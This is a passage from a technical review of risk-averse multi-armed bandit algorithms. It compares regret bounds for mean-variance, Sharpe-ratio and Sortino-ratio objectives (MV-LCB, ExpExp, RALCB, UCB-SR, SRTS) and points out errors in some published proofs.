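If two tied arms have means that differ by $\Gamma$ and the learner pulls one of them a fraction $f$ of the time, the loss per round is $\rho f(1-f)\Gamma^2$, or $f(1-f)\Gamma^2$ when the objective is negative variance. More data can't reduce this loss, because there is no better arm to find. The learner has to settle on one arm to avoid it, and optimistic algorithms are poorly suited to that because they keep returning to every arm that might still be best.

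### MV-LCB

Sani and colleagues' first algorithm, MV-LCB, adapts UCB1 to mean-variance. The name refers to a lower confidence bound because they minimise risk. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a known number of rounds $T$, the equivalent index for a learner who maximises mean-variance is

$$\hat\mu_i-\rho\,\hat\sigma_i^2+(1+5\rho)\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{s}}$$

after $s$ pulls of arm $i$, where $\hat\mu_i$ and $\hat\sigma_i^2$ are the average and variance of its rewards so far. With high probability, an inferior arm gets at most

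$$\frac{4(1+5\rho)^2\log T}{\Delta_i^2}+1$$

pulls. With $\rho=1$, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, this is about 199,000, or 18 times the UCB1 bound for average rewards.

Much of the increase comes from a loose bound on the error in the variance. Khurshid, Ghatak and Abdulla (2025), in *Variance-Optimal Arm Selection*, use a sharper inequality, and their bonus for variance alone is $\sqrt{2\log t/s}$ instead of $5\sqrt{\log T/s}$. This reduces the bound on pulls from about $100\log T/\Delta_i^2$ to about $8\log T/\Delta_i^2$. They look for the arm with the highest variance, which suits the buyer of a call option because the buyer gains from large price rises and can lose only the price of the option. The same bonus would work for a learner who wants the lowest variance. Their results leave out exploration risk, because they count pulls of the wrong arm and ignore the variance of the record.

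If only one arm is best, MV-LCB pulls the others about $\log T$ times, and both parts of its regret per round shrink like $\log T/T$. Sani and colleagues' theorem proves this rate, since its squared logarithm is divided by $T^2$, but they describe the rate as the slower $\log^2T/T$. They also simulated two normal arms with means 1 and 0.5 and variances 0.05 and 0.25, using variance as the only criterion. Each early pull of the second arm then adds about 0.2 to the cumulative regret for its higher variance and 0.25 for its different mean. Over 500 runs, both parts of the regret fell toward zero at the same rate.

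The theorem doesn't cover ties. When one arm always returns 0 and the other always returns 1, their indices differ only in their bonuses, so MV-LCB divides its pulls equally and has a regret of 1/4 per round however long it runs. For any $T$, arms that aren't exactly tied can still be close enough that MV-LCB divides its pulls about equally over $T$ rounds. By contrast, UCB's worst-case regret per round for average rewards shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt T$.

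### ExpExp

Sani and colleagues' second algorithm, ExpExp, avoids endless alternation because it is an explore-then-commit method: the learner pulls every arm equally often for a fixed number of rounds and then keeps to the leader. For variance minimisation, about $(T/4)^{2/3}$ pulls of each arm give an expected regret per round of at most

$$\frac{3K}{T^{1/3}},$$

however close the arms are. These figures come from the appendix. The main text has $(T/14)^{2/3}$ pulls and a factor of 2, but the appendix's argument gives a factor of about 2.75 for that schedule. The rate is $T^{-1/3}$ either way.

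Over a million rounds, ExpExp pulls each arm about 3,970 times before it commits to one. When one arm always gives a reward of 0 and the other always gives 1, ExpExp's rewards have a variance of about 0.004, compared with 0.25 for MV-LCB.

ExpExp also spends about $T^{2/3}$ rounds exploring when $\log T$ would be enough, so MV-LCB must eventually do better on problems with large gaps, though this can take a long time. For rewards between 0 and 1, two variances can differ by at most 0.25. Even at that gap and with perfect estimates, MV-LCB pulls the worse of two arms about 4,800 times in a million rounds, more than ExpExp does. But in Sani and colleagues' simulations, which ran for up to 250,000 rounds, MV-LCB converged faster when the gap was large. This suggests that they used a smaller bonus than their theorem requires.

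They also compared the algorithms on the hardest problems. For each number of rounds, they chose the pair of normal arms, with means up to 1.1 apart, that gave each algorithm its highest regret. MV-LCB's regret levelled off, while ExpExp's kept falling. With 15 arms, MV-LCB did better when most gaps were large. When more of the arms were close together, ExpExp eventually did better for some values of $\rho$.

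ExpExp does well on tied arms because it chooses between them almost at random and then stays with its choice. If the share $f$ of pulls that one of two tied arms receives varies from run to run, its expected exploration risk is

$$\rho\,\Gamma^2\bigl[\bar f(1-\bar f)-\operatorname{Var}(f)\bigr],$$

where $\bar f$ is the average of $f$ over runs. With ExpExp, $f$ is close to 0 in about half the runs and close to 1 in the others, so the two terms in the brackets nearly cancel. MV-LCB gives both arms half the pulls in every run, so there is no variance to subtract.

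*Bandit Allocational Instability* (2026) proves that any policy with the best possible worst-case regret for average rewards, of order $\sqrt T$, must have highly variable pull counts when arms are nearly tied. This can be a problem for whoever supplies the chosen option, because demand becomes unpredictable. Under mean-variance, however, the same variability reduces the expected regret.

### An exact formula and the log T rate

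Vakili and Zhao (2016), in *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit Problems under Mean-Variance Measure*, give an exact formula for the expected regret. A short way to derive it is to measure each reward from the best arm's mean instead of from the record's average $\bar X$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^T (X_t-\bar X)^2=\sum_{t=1}^T (X_t-\mu_*)^2-T(\bar X-\mu_*)^2.$$

Each pull of arm $i$ adds $\sigma_i^2+\Gamma_i^2$ to the expected value of the first sum on the right. The total regret, compared with pulling the best arm every time, is therefore

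$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}[\tau_i(T)]\,(\Delta_i+\rho\,\Gamma_i^2)\;-\;\rho T\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\bar X-\mu_*)^2\bigr]+\rho\,\sigma_*^2.$$

When the learner pulls the other arms often, the record's average moves toward them, and the middle term corrects for this shift. If two tied arms each get half the pulls, the correction cancels half of the first sum.

As with CVaR, the oracle may switch arms when there are few rounds. Suppose $\rho=1$ and there are two rounds and two normal arms, with means 0 and 1 and variances 1 and 2.1. The first arm has the higher mean-variance, −1 against −1.1, and pulling it twice gives an expected score of −0.5. Vakili and Zhao's alternative starts with the first arm and switches to the second if the first reward is at least 0.5. This scores about −0.33, because after a high first reward the second arm's higher mean outweighs its extra variance. Switching adds very little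 over many rounds. If only one arm is best, the oracle's total advantage over always pulling it has an upper limit that doesn't grow with $T$.

The best growth rate of total regret for a fixed set of arms is therefore still $\log T$. A policy that does well on every problem must pull each inferior arm about $\log T$ times, as Lai and Robbins showed for average rewards, and each pull adds about $\Delta_i+\rho\,\Gamma_i^2$ to the regret. Vakili and Zhao prove this lower bound for single-parameter families of distributions.

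MV-UCB matches the lower bound's growth rate when a single arm is best. It is a version of MV-LCB with an adjustable bonus and with $\log t$ in place of $\log T$, so the learner doesn't need to know $T$. Sani and colleagues proved only a bound of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, for the rewards actually received, because they added a separate allowance for chance errors. The exact formula makes this allowance unnecessary.

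### Why the worst case is $T^{2/3}$

Sani and colleagues left open whether any policy could improve on ExpExp's worst-case rate. Vakili and Zhao proved that none can by showing that, for every policy and every large $T$, some set of arms gives a total regret of at least order $T^{2/3}$.

Their proof for variance uses two bandit problems. In both, the first arm gives normal rewards with mean 3/4 and variance close to 3/16. The second arm gives a reward of 1 with probability slightly above 1/4 in one problem and slightly below 1/4 in the other, and a reward of 0 otherwise. Its variance rises with this probability, so the second arm is worse than the first by a small gap $\Delta$ when the probability is above 1/4 and better by the same gap when it is below. The two arms' means differ by about 1/2 in both problems.

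To tell the worlds apart, the learner needs about $1/\Delta^2$ pulls of the second arm. If the first arm is best, each of these pulls costs about 1/4, however small $\Delta$ is, because the means are so far apart. If the learner doesn't find out which world it is in, it may stay with the wrong arm and lose $\Delta$ in every round. Ignoring constants, the two costs balance when

$$\frac{1}{\Delta^2}=\Delta T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta=T^{-1/3},$$

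and both are then $T^{2/3}$.

For average rewards, each pull of the inferior arm adds only $\Delta$ to the regret. Detecting the gap takes about $1/\Delta^2$ pulls, which add about $\Delta\times 1/\Delta^2=1/\Delta$. This equals $\Delta T$, the regret from pulling the inferior arm in every round, when $\Delta=1/\sqrt T$. The hardest gaps are smaller than under mean-variance and take more pulls to detect, but each pull adds so little regret that the total is only $\sqrt T$.

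| Total regret | Fixed arms, one of them best | Hardest arms for each $T$ | Hardest case at $T=10^6$, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | $\log T$ | $\sqrt T$ | 1,000 |
| Mean-variance of the record | $\log T$ | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |

One step in Vakili and Zhao's proof overstates the bound by writing it as $\log T/\Delta^2$. At $\Delta=T^{-1/3}$, this would be $T^{2/3}\log T$, which is more than ExpExp's regret. The logarithm in their calculation is only a constant at this gap, so the $T^{2/3}$ result still holds.

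Vakili and Zhao match the lower bound with MV-DSEE, their name for ExpExp and similar policies. Its worst-case regret has the same order as the bound when it explores for about $T^{2/3}$ rounds. They describe the exploration as interleaved with exploitation, but it has to come first when arms may be tied. Suppose the learner has spent $t^{2/3}$ rounds exploring two tied arms by each round $t$, and otherwise pulls the current leader. The arm leading at the halfway point has about a one in five chance of not leading at the end. In those runs both arms get a substantial share of the pulls, so the exploration risk doesn't shrink as $T$ grows.

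They leave open whether a single policy can achieve both rates without changing its settings. If the learner knows $T$ and one arm is best, simply combining the two ideas is enough. The learner pulls all arms equally until one is clearly best or about $T^{2/3}$ rounds have passed, then pulls only the leading arm. For fixed arms, exploration ends after about $\log T$ rounds. For arms too close to separate in time, the limit keeps the regret from exploration to order $T^{2/3}$, and choosing the wrong arm adds no more than that order on average.

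### Sub-Gaussian and dependent arms

MV-UCB's main guarantee assumes that squared deviations from the mean are sub-Gaussian. Normal rewards don't satisfy this, because squaring makes the tails heavier. Hu, Charpentier and colleagues (2022), in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem Under the Mean-Variance Setting*, require only that the rewards themselves be sub-Gaussian. Their Risk-Aware Lower Confidence Bound algorithm (RALCB) doesn't need to know $T$. For variance alone, its bonus after $s$ pulls is

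$$\kappa^2\left(32\max\bigl\{\sqrt{x/2},\,x\bigr\}+x\right),\qquad x=\frac{8\log t}{s},$$

where $\kappa$ is a known bound on the tails that must be at least as large as every arm's standard deviation. When an arm has few pulls, the bonus grows like $1/s$ instead of $1/\sqrt s$, to allow for the heavier tails of squared rewards.

Hu and colleagues prove that the expected regret per round is of order $\log T/T$. They allow several arms to tie for best, but their bound omits the exploration risk from switching among them. For the two arms that always return 0 and 1 respectively, the bound gives a regret of zero under negative variance, but the true regret is 1/4. The theorem therefore holds only if there is a single best arm or the tied arms have equal means.

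In simulations with 15 normal arms and 30,000 rounds, RALCB pulled the best arm much more often than MV-LCB. With variance as the only criterion, RALCB pulled it 27,443 times in one run, and MV-LCB 4,363 times. At $\rho=1$, the counts were 14,078 and 3,454. When the mean mattered far more than the variance, the two algorithms performed about equally well.

The sizes of the bonuses probably explain most of this difference. In Hu and colleagues' pseudocode, MV-LCB's bonus is about 2.8 times as large as the one Sani and colleagues recommend. RALCB's bonus must have been far smaller than its own theorem requires. In the variance-only run, RALCB pulled the second arm just 110 times, although that arm's gap was only 0.29. One arm had a variance of 0.85, so $\kappa^2$ should have been at least 0.85, which would have given an arm with 110 pulls a bonus of about 21 at the end. The simulations are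 good evidence that an algorithm can work well with much less exploration than the proofs require, but not that RALCB's index is better than MV-LCB's.

Hu and colleagues also allow the arms' rewards in the same round to depend on each other. This makes no difference when the learner pulls one arm per round, because it never sees two rewards from the same round. In their simulations, regret was the same for correlations from −0.5 to 1. Dependence matters only if some arms are portfolios of several assets.

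In a test on 30 large American stocks from 1996 to 2021, RALCB finished with 7.50 times its initial wealth, and an equally weighted portfolio finished with 7.35 times. But the portfolio was about a third less volatile, so most risk-averse investors would prefer it. Hu and colleagues attribute RALCB's higher volatility to holding only one stock per period. They add that stock picking isn't really a bandit problem, because investors can see the prices of stocks they don't own.

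Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with the probability that it is the best, also achieves logarithmic regret. In *Thompson Sampling Algorithms for Mean-Variance Bandits*, Zhu and Tan (2020) found that it did much better than confidence-bound algorithms in simulations. *Asymptotic Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Risk-Averse Bandits with Sub-Gaussian Rewards* (2026) extends the approach to every continuous criterion.

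### Should switching count as risk?

Exploration risk matters if one person receives all the rewards and dislikes ups and downs along the way. Vakili and Zhao give the example of a financial security, whose volatility is the variance of its returns over time. They note that for retirement savings the final total may matter more than the path, and the two goals can favour opposite policies.

Sani and colleagues illustrate the difference with two arms, one that always gives a reward of 0 and one that always gives 1. If a learner alternates between them, its record has variance 1/4, but its total is $T/2$ in every run. Picking one arm at random and keeping to it gives a record with no variance, but the total is either 0 or $T$. A saver who wants a predictable total should alternate, even though the mean-variance of the record penalises it.

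The criterion can also discourage a learner from switching to an arm that is plainly better. Suppose $\rho=1$ and a learner has been pulling an arm that always pays 0 when an arm that always pays 4 turns up. If a share $f$ of the rounds remains, switching gives a final score of

$$4f-16f(1-f)=4f(4f-3),$$

while staying gives 0. Once more than a quarter of the rounds have passed, the criterion favours staying, although every remaining reward would be higher after a switch. Few people would accept this advice about their own money. The problem can't arise when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\rho$ is at most one half, because mean-variance is then monotone.

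Sani and colleagues and Vakili and Zhao both use clinical trials as a motivation, but the case for counting exploration risk is weaker there because each patient bears the risk of only one treatment. A health service might still object to giving similar patients treatments with different average benefits, but on grounds of fairness rather than the risk to any one patient.

Per-arm regret leaves out exploration risk, so pulling a nearly tied arm adds only the small gap $\Delta$ to the regret. Worst-case regret then grows like $\sqrt T$, up to a logarithmic factor, as it does for average rewards.

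## Learning with Sharpe and Sortino ratios

Exploration can do far more harm when the objective divides by risk than when it subtracts risk. With a target of 0.5 and $\varepsilon=0.01$, arm A has the highest Sharpe ratio of the three arms, 2.83, because its rewards hardly vary. Suppose a learner pulls A in 999 of every 1,000 rounds and C in the other. The variance of the record rises only from 0.010 to 0.012, but the record's Sharpe ratio falls to 2.71. This loss of 0.12 is more than 60 times the per-arm regret. The learner also has to find out that A is best, and a ratio is harder to estimate than a mean or a variance.

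### Errors above and below the line

After two pulls of arm A, there is a 50% chance that both rewards are the same, which makes the estimated variance 0. The estimated Sharpe ratio is then infinite without $\varepsilon$, and either 3 or 5 with $\varepsilon=0.01$.

The estimate for arm C can stay wrong for longer. Until its first loss, C looks like an arm that always gives a reward of 2, with a Sharpe ratio of 15, when the true value is 0.91. There is a 35% chance that ten pulls contain no loss. An optimistic learner corrects this error because it keeps pulling C until a loss occurs. A learner that explores for a fixed time and then commits may never correct it.

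Errors in the numerator and denominator can also reinforce each other or cancel. An unexpected loss from C lowers the average and raises the variance, both of which lower the ratio. An unexpected windfall from B raises both the average and the variance, so the effects on the ratio nearly cancel. The two arms' reward distributions are mirror images, so the learner estimates their means and variances equally accurately. Yet after 100 pulls, C's estimated Sharpe ratio is typically off by about 0.22 and B's by only about 0.01.

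For normal rewards the two errors are independent. If $S$ is the true ratio and $\varepsilon$ is negligible, the standard error after $n$ pulls is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+S^2/2}{n}}.$$

The 1 comes from the error in the average, which is about $\sigma/\sqrt n$ and becomes $1/\sqrt n$ after dividing by $\sigma$. The other term comes from the estimated variance, which has a relative error of about $\sqrt{2/n}$. Taking the square root to get the standard deviation halves that relative error, and multiplying by $S$ gives $S/\sqrt{2n}$. Adding the squares of the two errors gives the formula.

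Most Sharpe ratios in finance are small enough that nearly all the error in estimating them comes from estimating the average return. If two funds have monthly ratios of 0.3 and 0.2, an analyst needs about 826 months, or 69 years, of returns from each fund for the difference between the ratios to be twice its standard error.

### Choosing ε

The constant $\varepsilon$ limits how far a small estimated variance can inflate the ratio. It is also part of the criterion, so it can change which arm is best. As $\varepsilon$ grows, differences in variance matter less and the ranking approaches the ranking by mean. Of the three arms, A has the highest Sharpe ratio when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.21, and C has the highest above that.

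A very small $\varepsilon$ causes the opposite problem. An arm that always pays 0.51 barely exceeds the target, but its variance is 0, so its ratio is $0.01/\sqrt\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.000006, this arm ranks above A. Learning also becomes much harder, as U-UCB's bounds showed. The choice of $\varepsilon$ should therefore reflect how small a variance the decision-maker cares about, in squared units of reward, as well as what keeps the algorithm stable.

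### When an adversary chooses the rewards

Some theories of learning let an adversary choose the rewards instead of assuming that they come from fixed distributions. The learner tries to do nearly as well as the best single option in hindsight. When performance is measured by total reward, the learner's average regret per round can shrink to zero. Even-Dar, Kearns and Wortman (2006), in *Risk-Sensitive Online Learning*, proved that no learner can guarantee this for either the Sharpe ratio or mean-variance.

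A small example shows the difficulty. Set the target to 0 and $\varepsilon$ to 0.01. For the first half of the rounds, one option always pays 1 and another always pays 2. The adversary then chooses between two continuations:

- The first option keeps paying 1 and the second drops to 0. The first option finishes with a ratio of 10.
- The first option drops to 0 and the second keeps paying 2. The second option finishes with a ratio of 20.

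A learner who starts with the first option does well in the first continuation, but in the second its record is at best half 1s and half 2s, with a ratio of 2.9 instead of 20. A learner who starts with the second option gets at most 2.9 in the first continuation. Dividing the first half equally between the options gives at most 2.8 and 3.9 in the two continuations. Neither seeing what every option paid nor playing for longer helps, because the early rewards remain half of the record.

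When the reward distributions are fixed, early rewards are evidence about later ones. If one arm is best, the learner can identify it with about $\log T$ pulls of the others, which become a vanishing share of all pulls as $T$ grows. Ties are still a problem because mixing tied arms can lower the ratio. For example, normal arms with means 1 and 2 and standard deviations 1 and 2 both have a Sharpe ratio of 1 when the target and $\varepsilon$ are 0, but an equal mixture of the two has a ratio of 0.90.

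Vakili, Boukouvalas and Zhao proved in *Decision Variance in Risk-Averse Online Learning* that, even with random rewards, total mean-variance regret can grow in proportion to $T$ when the arms are as hard as possible for each $T$. For fixed arms, it grows only like $\log T$. The worst-case rate is higher than the $T^{2/3}$ rate for variance within a single run because their measure also includes how much the learner's choices vary from run to run.

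Even-Dar and colleagues also tested modified algorithms for the adversarial problem. One had a better Sharpe ratio, mean-variance and final wealth than the standard version. The impossibility result rules out a guarantee against every sequence of rewards, but accounting for risk can still help on some sequences.

### Squaring the ratio: UCB-RSSR

Khurshid, Abdulla and Ghatak (2024), in *Optimizing Sharpe Ratio*, avoid the square root by maximising the regularised square Sharpe ratio,

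$$\frac{\mu^2}{L+\sigma^2}.$$

With a target of 0 and $L=\varepsilon$, this is the square of the Sharpe ratio used here. Squaring is guaranteed to preserve the ranking only if no mean is below the target. For example, arms with means 1 and −1 and the same variance get the same score.

Squaring also changes how much regret each mistake adds. Ratios of 0.2 and 0.3 differ by 0.05 after squaring, while ratios of 2.9 and 3.0 differ by 0.59. Regret bounds for the squared ratio therefore aren't directly comparable with bounds for the ratio itself.

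The UCB-RSSR algorithm computes an index for each arm by adding a bonus to the arm's estimated squared ratio. The bonus comes from a confidence bound that combines Hoeffding's inequality for the mean with McDiarmid's inequality for the variance. The bound's width depends on the rewards seen so far. Before using the index, the learner pulls every arm equally often for a fixed fraction of all rounds, called the pilot fraction. This prevents it from relying on a variance estimated from two or three rewards.

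For two arms with bounded rewards, Khurshid and colleagues obtain per-arm regret of order $\log T$. Such a rate can hold only if the pilot fraction shrinks as $T$ grows. If the fraction stayed at 1%, each arm would get at least 5,000 pulls in a million rounds and 50,000 in ten million, so regret would grow in proportion to $T$.

In simulations with uniform, truncated normal and truncated gamma rewards, UCB-RSSR did better than U-UCB and adaptations of two mean-variance algorithms. Beating U-UCB shows little if that algorithm uses the constants from its proof. With those constants, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and rewards between 0 and 1, its bonus for the Sharpe ratio is still above 200 after a million pulls of an arm, although no ratio can exceed 10, so it would pull all the arms about equally often.

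The paper also considers the setting where a learner has a fixed number of pulls to identify the best arm and the rewards along the way don't count. Its SHSR algorithm pulls all remaining arms equally, drops the half with the lowest estimated ratios and repeats. SuRSR drops one arm at a time. Both have proven bounds on the probability of choosing the wrong arm.

### UCB-SR and the missing ε

In their later paper on variance, Khurshid and colleagues return to the ordinary ratio, $S=\mu/\sigma$, with a target of 0 and no $\varepsilon$. Their UCB-SR algorithm gives an arm with $s$ pulls the index

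$$\hat S+\sqrt{\frac{\log(4t^2)}{C s}}.$$

For sub-Gaussian rewards, they state that the total per-arm regret is at most $9\log T/(C\Delta_i)$ for each inferior arm, plus a constant. The learner must choose $C$ small enough for every arm, but how small depends on the unknown means and variances. In their argument, $C$ is never above $1/32$. With a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the bound then corresponds to at least about 400,000 pulls of an inferior arm. They report no simulations of UCB-SR.

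The theorem depends on an inequality for the estimated ratio. It says that after $n$ pulls the probability of an error of at least $\eta$ is at most

$$4\exp\bigl(-cn\min(\eta^2,\eta)\bigr).$$

The bound can't hold for every $\eta$. With probability $0.9^n$, arm C's first $n$ rewards are all 2. The estimated ratio is then infinite, so the error exceeds any $\eta$, while the bound shrinks to zero as $\eta$ grows. The proof shows that the estimated standard deviation is probably at least half the true one, but leaves out the probability that it isn't.

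The gap matters because a zero variance can make the ratio minus infinity as well as plus infinity. Suppose arm B has a ratio of 1.17 and arm C a ratio of 1.33, with a target of 0, and the learner starts by pulling each arm twice. There is a 1% chance that both of C's rewards are −2. C's estimated ratio is then minus infinity, and adding a finite bonus doesn't change that. After B's first windfall, the learner pulls B forever, so its expected regret grows in proportion to $T$.

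A positive $\varepsilon$ would remove this trap, because the estimate stays finite and the growing bonus eventually brings C back. The learner could also avoid it by starting with a number of pulls that grows like $\log T$, which makes an unbroken run of losses very unlikely. For arm C, six initial pulls reduce the probability of such a run to one in a million.

### Sampling a plausible ratio: SRTS

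*Order Optimal Regret Bounds for Sharpe Ratio Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Shah, Khurshid and Ghatak, 2025) uses Thompson sampling instead of a bonus. Its algorithm, Sharpe Ratio Thompson Sampling (SRTS), assumes normal rewards. After $s$ pulls of an arm have given rewards with average $\hat\mu$ and variance $\hat\sigma^2$, it proceeds as follows.

1. Draw a precision $\tau$, the reciprocal of a plausible variance, from a gamma distribution with shape $\frac12+\frac s2$ and rate $\frac12+\frac s2\hat\sigma^2$.
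2. Draw a plausible mean $\theta$ from a normal distribution with mean $\hat\mu$ and variance $1/s$.
3. Compute $\theta/(L_0+\rho/\tau)$, where $L_0$ is a small constant and $\rho$ is the weight on variance.
4. After doing this for every arm, pull the arm with the highest result.

An arm with few pulls has widely varying draws, so it sometimes ranks highest and the algorithm pulls it again. As data accumulate, the draws settle near the estimates.

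The algorithm's objective isn't the usual Sharpe ratio, because it divides by variance instead of standard deviation:

$$\xi=\frac{\mu}{L_0+\rho\sigma^2}.$$

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose two arms have means 1 and 3 and standard deviations 1 and 2. Their usual ratios are 1 and 1.5, so the second arm ranks higher. With $\rho=1$ and $L_0=0.1$, their new scores are 0.91 and 0.73, so the first arm ranks higher, as it does for every $L_0$ below 0.5.

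The usual ratio, $\mu/\sigma$, is better justified for an investor who can choose how much to hold. Half a position in the second arm, with the rest in cash that earns nothing, has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1, so it is as risky as the first arm and pays more. Halving a position leaves $\mu/\sigma$ unchanged but doubles $\mu/\sigma^2$, so scaling down an arm's rewards is enough to raise its score on the second ratio.

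The second sampling step also depends on the unit of reward. SRTS samples the mean with variance $1/s$, while the standard Bayesian calculation gives $1/(s\tau)$. As a result, SRTS explores more than necessary when the reward variance is below 1 and too little when it is above 1. Suppose the best arm's variance is 4. With probability roughly $T^{-1/4}$, its first reward is below $-\sqrt{2\log T}$. The chance of drawing a positive mean for it is then less than $1/T$ in each round, so the learner may well never pull it again. Expected regret therefore grows at least roughly like $T^{3/4}$ if the other arm has a positive score.

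### What the regret decomposition gets wrong

Shah and colleagues measure regret by the ratio of the whole record. They bound the total by

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}[\tau_i(T)]\left(\xi_1-\frac{\mu_i}{L_0+\frac{\rho}{2}\Lambda^2+\rho\sum_j\sigma_j^2}\right)+\text{constant},$$

where arm 1 is best and $\Lambda$ is the largest difference between two means. The sum includes arm 1 itself. In the example with means 1 and 3, each pull of the best arm adds 0.77 to the bound. A learner who always made the right choice would therefore have a bound that grows in proportion to $T$, so the decomposition can't give logarithmic regret.

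A calculation like the one for mean-variance gives the actual cost of an occasional pull. Write $D_i=L_0+\rho\sigma_i^2$, $\Delta_i=\xi_1-\xi_i$ and $\Gamma_i=\mu_i-\mu_1$. If the learner pulls arm 1 nearly all the time, each pull of arm $i$ adds about

$$\frac{\Delta_i D_i+\rho\,\xi_1\Gamma_i^2}{D_1}$$

to the total regret. The second term in the numerator is the cost of mixing arms with different means. In the example, each pull of the second arm costs about 4.0, although the gap between the two scores is only 0.18.

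With this formula, a logarithmic bound on pulls would give logarithmic regret, apart from the effects of chance. The main part of Shah and colleagues' bound on pulls of arm $i$ is

$$\max\left\{\frac{2\log(2T)}{(\mu_1-\mu_i)^2},\ \frac{\log(2T)}{h(\sigma_i^2/\sigma_1^2)}\right\},\qquad h(x)=\frac{x-1-\log x}{2}.$$

The expression doesn't depend on the gap between the arms' ratios, which can't be right in general. With $\rho=1$ and $L_0=0.1$, an arm with mean 2 and variance 1.9 has a ratio of 1.00, and an arm with mean 1 and variance 0.91 has a ratio of 0.99. The expression gives about 135 pulls of the second arm in a million rounds. That is plenty to establish that the arms differ, but not which has the higher ratio, because estimating the second arm's ratio to within 0.01 takes about 25,000 pulls.

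The error comes from treating the mean and variance separately. An inferior arm's sampled score can reach the best arm's score only if its sampled mean is high enough or its sampled variance is low enough. Both events are rare if the best arm has the higher mean and the lower variance. But if the best arm has both the higher mean and the higher variance, the inferior arm's sampled variance is low enough almost every time. The proof therefore covers only the easy case, where the best arm has the higher mean and the lower variance, and even then the sampling step requires rewards to be measured in a suitable unit.

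### Can pull counts vary this little?

The analysis also uses a lemma that the variance of $\tau_i(T)$ is at most $T/2$ for every policy. A simple policy disproves it. The learner pulls arm 1 once and keeps to it if the reward is above the median. Otherwise, the learner pulls arm 2 for the rest of the run. Arm 1 gets either $T$ pulls or one, with equal probability, so the variance of its count is

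$$\frac{(T-1)^2}{4}.$$

At 20,000 rounds this is about 100 million, while the lemma's bound is 10,000. The proof uses the Efron–Stein inequality, which bounds the variance of a function of independent variables by changing one variable at a time. Shah and colleagues apply it to the arms pulled in each round, assuming that changing one leaves the others unchanged. But a bandit learner's later choices depend on earlier rewards, and here one reward determines all of them. Cassel and colleagues made a similar mistake with Hoeffding's inequality in their 2018 proof.

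The upper bound can hold without the lemma if the learner pulls inferior arms only about $\log T$ times. A pull count can't exceed $T$, so its variance is at most $T$ times its expected value, or order $T\log T$. Using this variance bound in the proof turns one constant into a term of order $\log T$, which leaves the overall rate unchanged.

The lower bound is harder to rescue. It applies to any policy that pulls inferior arms fewer than about $T^\alpha$ times, for some $\alpha$ below 1. The same argument then allows an error term as large as $T^\alpha$, which could swamp the $\log T$ being proved. The claimed bound is, up to constants,

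$$\sum_{i\ne1}\frac{\Delta_i D_i}{D_{\max}\,I_i}\log T,$$

where $I_i$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between arm $i$ and the best arm, and $D_{\max}$ is the largest $D_i$. It also leaves out the cost of mixing different means. In the example with means 1 and 3, it counts 0.18 per pull where the actual cost is about 4.0. Logarithmic growth is still the natural expectation for fixed arms with one clear winner, but the matching bounds in the paper don't establish it.

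### The SRTS simulations

The simulations are better evidence for SRTS than the theorems are. Shah and colleagues used the ten normal arms from an experiment by Sani and colleagues, with means from 0.10 to 0.79 and variances from 0.05 to 0.85. Over 500 runs of 20,000 rounds, SRTS had lower regret than UCB-RSSR and U-UCB at $\rho=1$, and the lowest regret at every $\rho$ they tried between 0.001 and 1,000. All the variances are below 1, so the sampling step explores too much rather than too little.

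The best of these ten arms depends on $L_0$:

| $L_0$ | Mean of the best arm | Variance of the best arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

For every $L_0$ up to 1, the largest value they consider, the best arm at $\rho=1$ differs from the arm with the highest mean. Their bound on pulls therefore doesn't apply to their main experiment.

The comparison with UCB-RSSR may also be uneven. With a constant of 0.1 in both formulas, the arm with mean 0.55 has the highest squared ratio, while the arm with mean 0.41 has the highest SRTS score. Unless Shah and colleagues changed UCB-RSSR's objective, it would keep accumulating regret by their measure even with full knowledge of the arms.

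All three algorithms had lower regret as $\rho$ increased. Shah and colleagues say this is because a heavier penalty on variance widens the gaps between arms. But a large $\rho$ also shrinks every score. At $\rho=1{,}000$ no arm scores above 0.003, so even a poor choice adds almost no regret.

### Sortino ratios and rare shortfalls

Results for the Sortino ratio come mainly from general theories, such as the bounds for U-UCB and for choosing assortments. Xi and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for a Thompson sampling version of their assortment algorithm. UCB-RSSR, UCB-SR and SRTS all estimate the variance, so their results don't carry over to the Sortino ratio.

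The Sortino ratio is safer to learn in one respect. If the average reward is $d$ below the target, the below-target semi-variance is at least $d^2$, so the ratio can't fall below −1. Even without $\varepsilon$, an unlucky start therefore can't produce the estimate of minus infinity that makes UCB-SR abandon a good arm.

A lucky start is more of a problem because, as with semi-variance, the learner finds out about shortfalls only when they occur. Take again a normal arm with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and a target of 0. A shortfall occurs about once in 741 pulls, so there is an 87% chance of seeing none in the first 100. What happens next depends on $\varepsilon$:

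| $\varepsilon$ | True Sortino ratio | Estimate with no shortfalls and an average of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29.7 | 30 |
| 0.0001 | 172 | 300 |

With the larger $\varepsilon$, the estimate is accurate only because the true semi-variance, 0.0002, has almost no effect on the ratio, which is then close to a multiple of the mean. With the smaller $\varepsilon$, the semi-variance does affect the ratio, but the learner can't yet estimate it accurately.

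Without $\varepsilon$, estimating this arm's Sortino ratio to within about 10% takes roughly 90,000 pulls, compared with about 61 for its Sharpe ratio. Most of the difference comes from the rarity of shortfalls, and the rest from their uneven sizes, since a few large ones dominate the average squared shortfall. Assuming normal rewards would again avoid most of these pulls, but if the lower tail were heavier than normal, the estimate would understate the risk that the Sortino ratio is meant to measure.

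## Thompson sampling and the lowest possible regret

A learner can save tens of thousands of pulls by assuming that rewards are normal. It can also waste that many by using a bonus designed for the worst possible distribution. To judge either choice, we need to know the minimum number of times a learner must pull a worse arm. For some criteria, Thompson sampling provably achieves this minimum without a bonus.

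### Sampling instead of a bonus

A learner using Thompson sampling keeps beliefs about what each arm's reward distribution might be. In each round, it draws one candidate distribution per arm at random from these beliefs, computes each candidate's score, and pulls the arm whose candidate scores highest.

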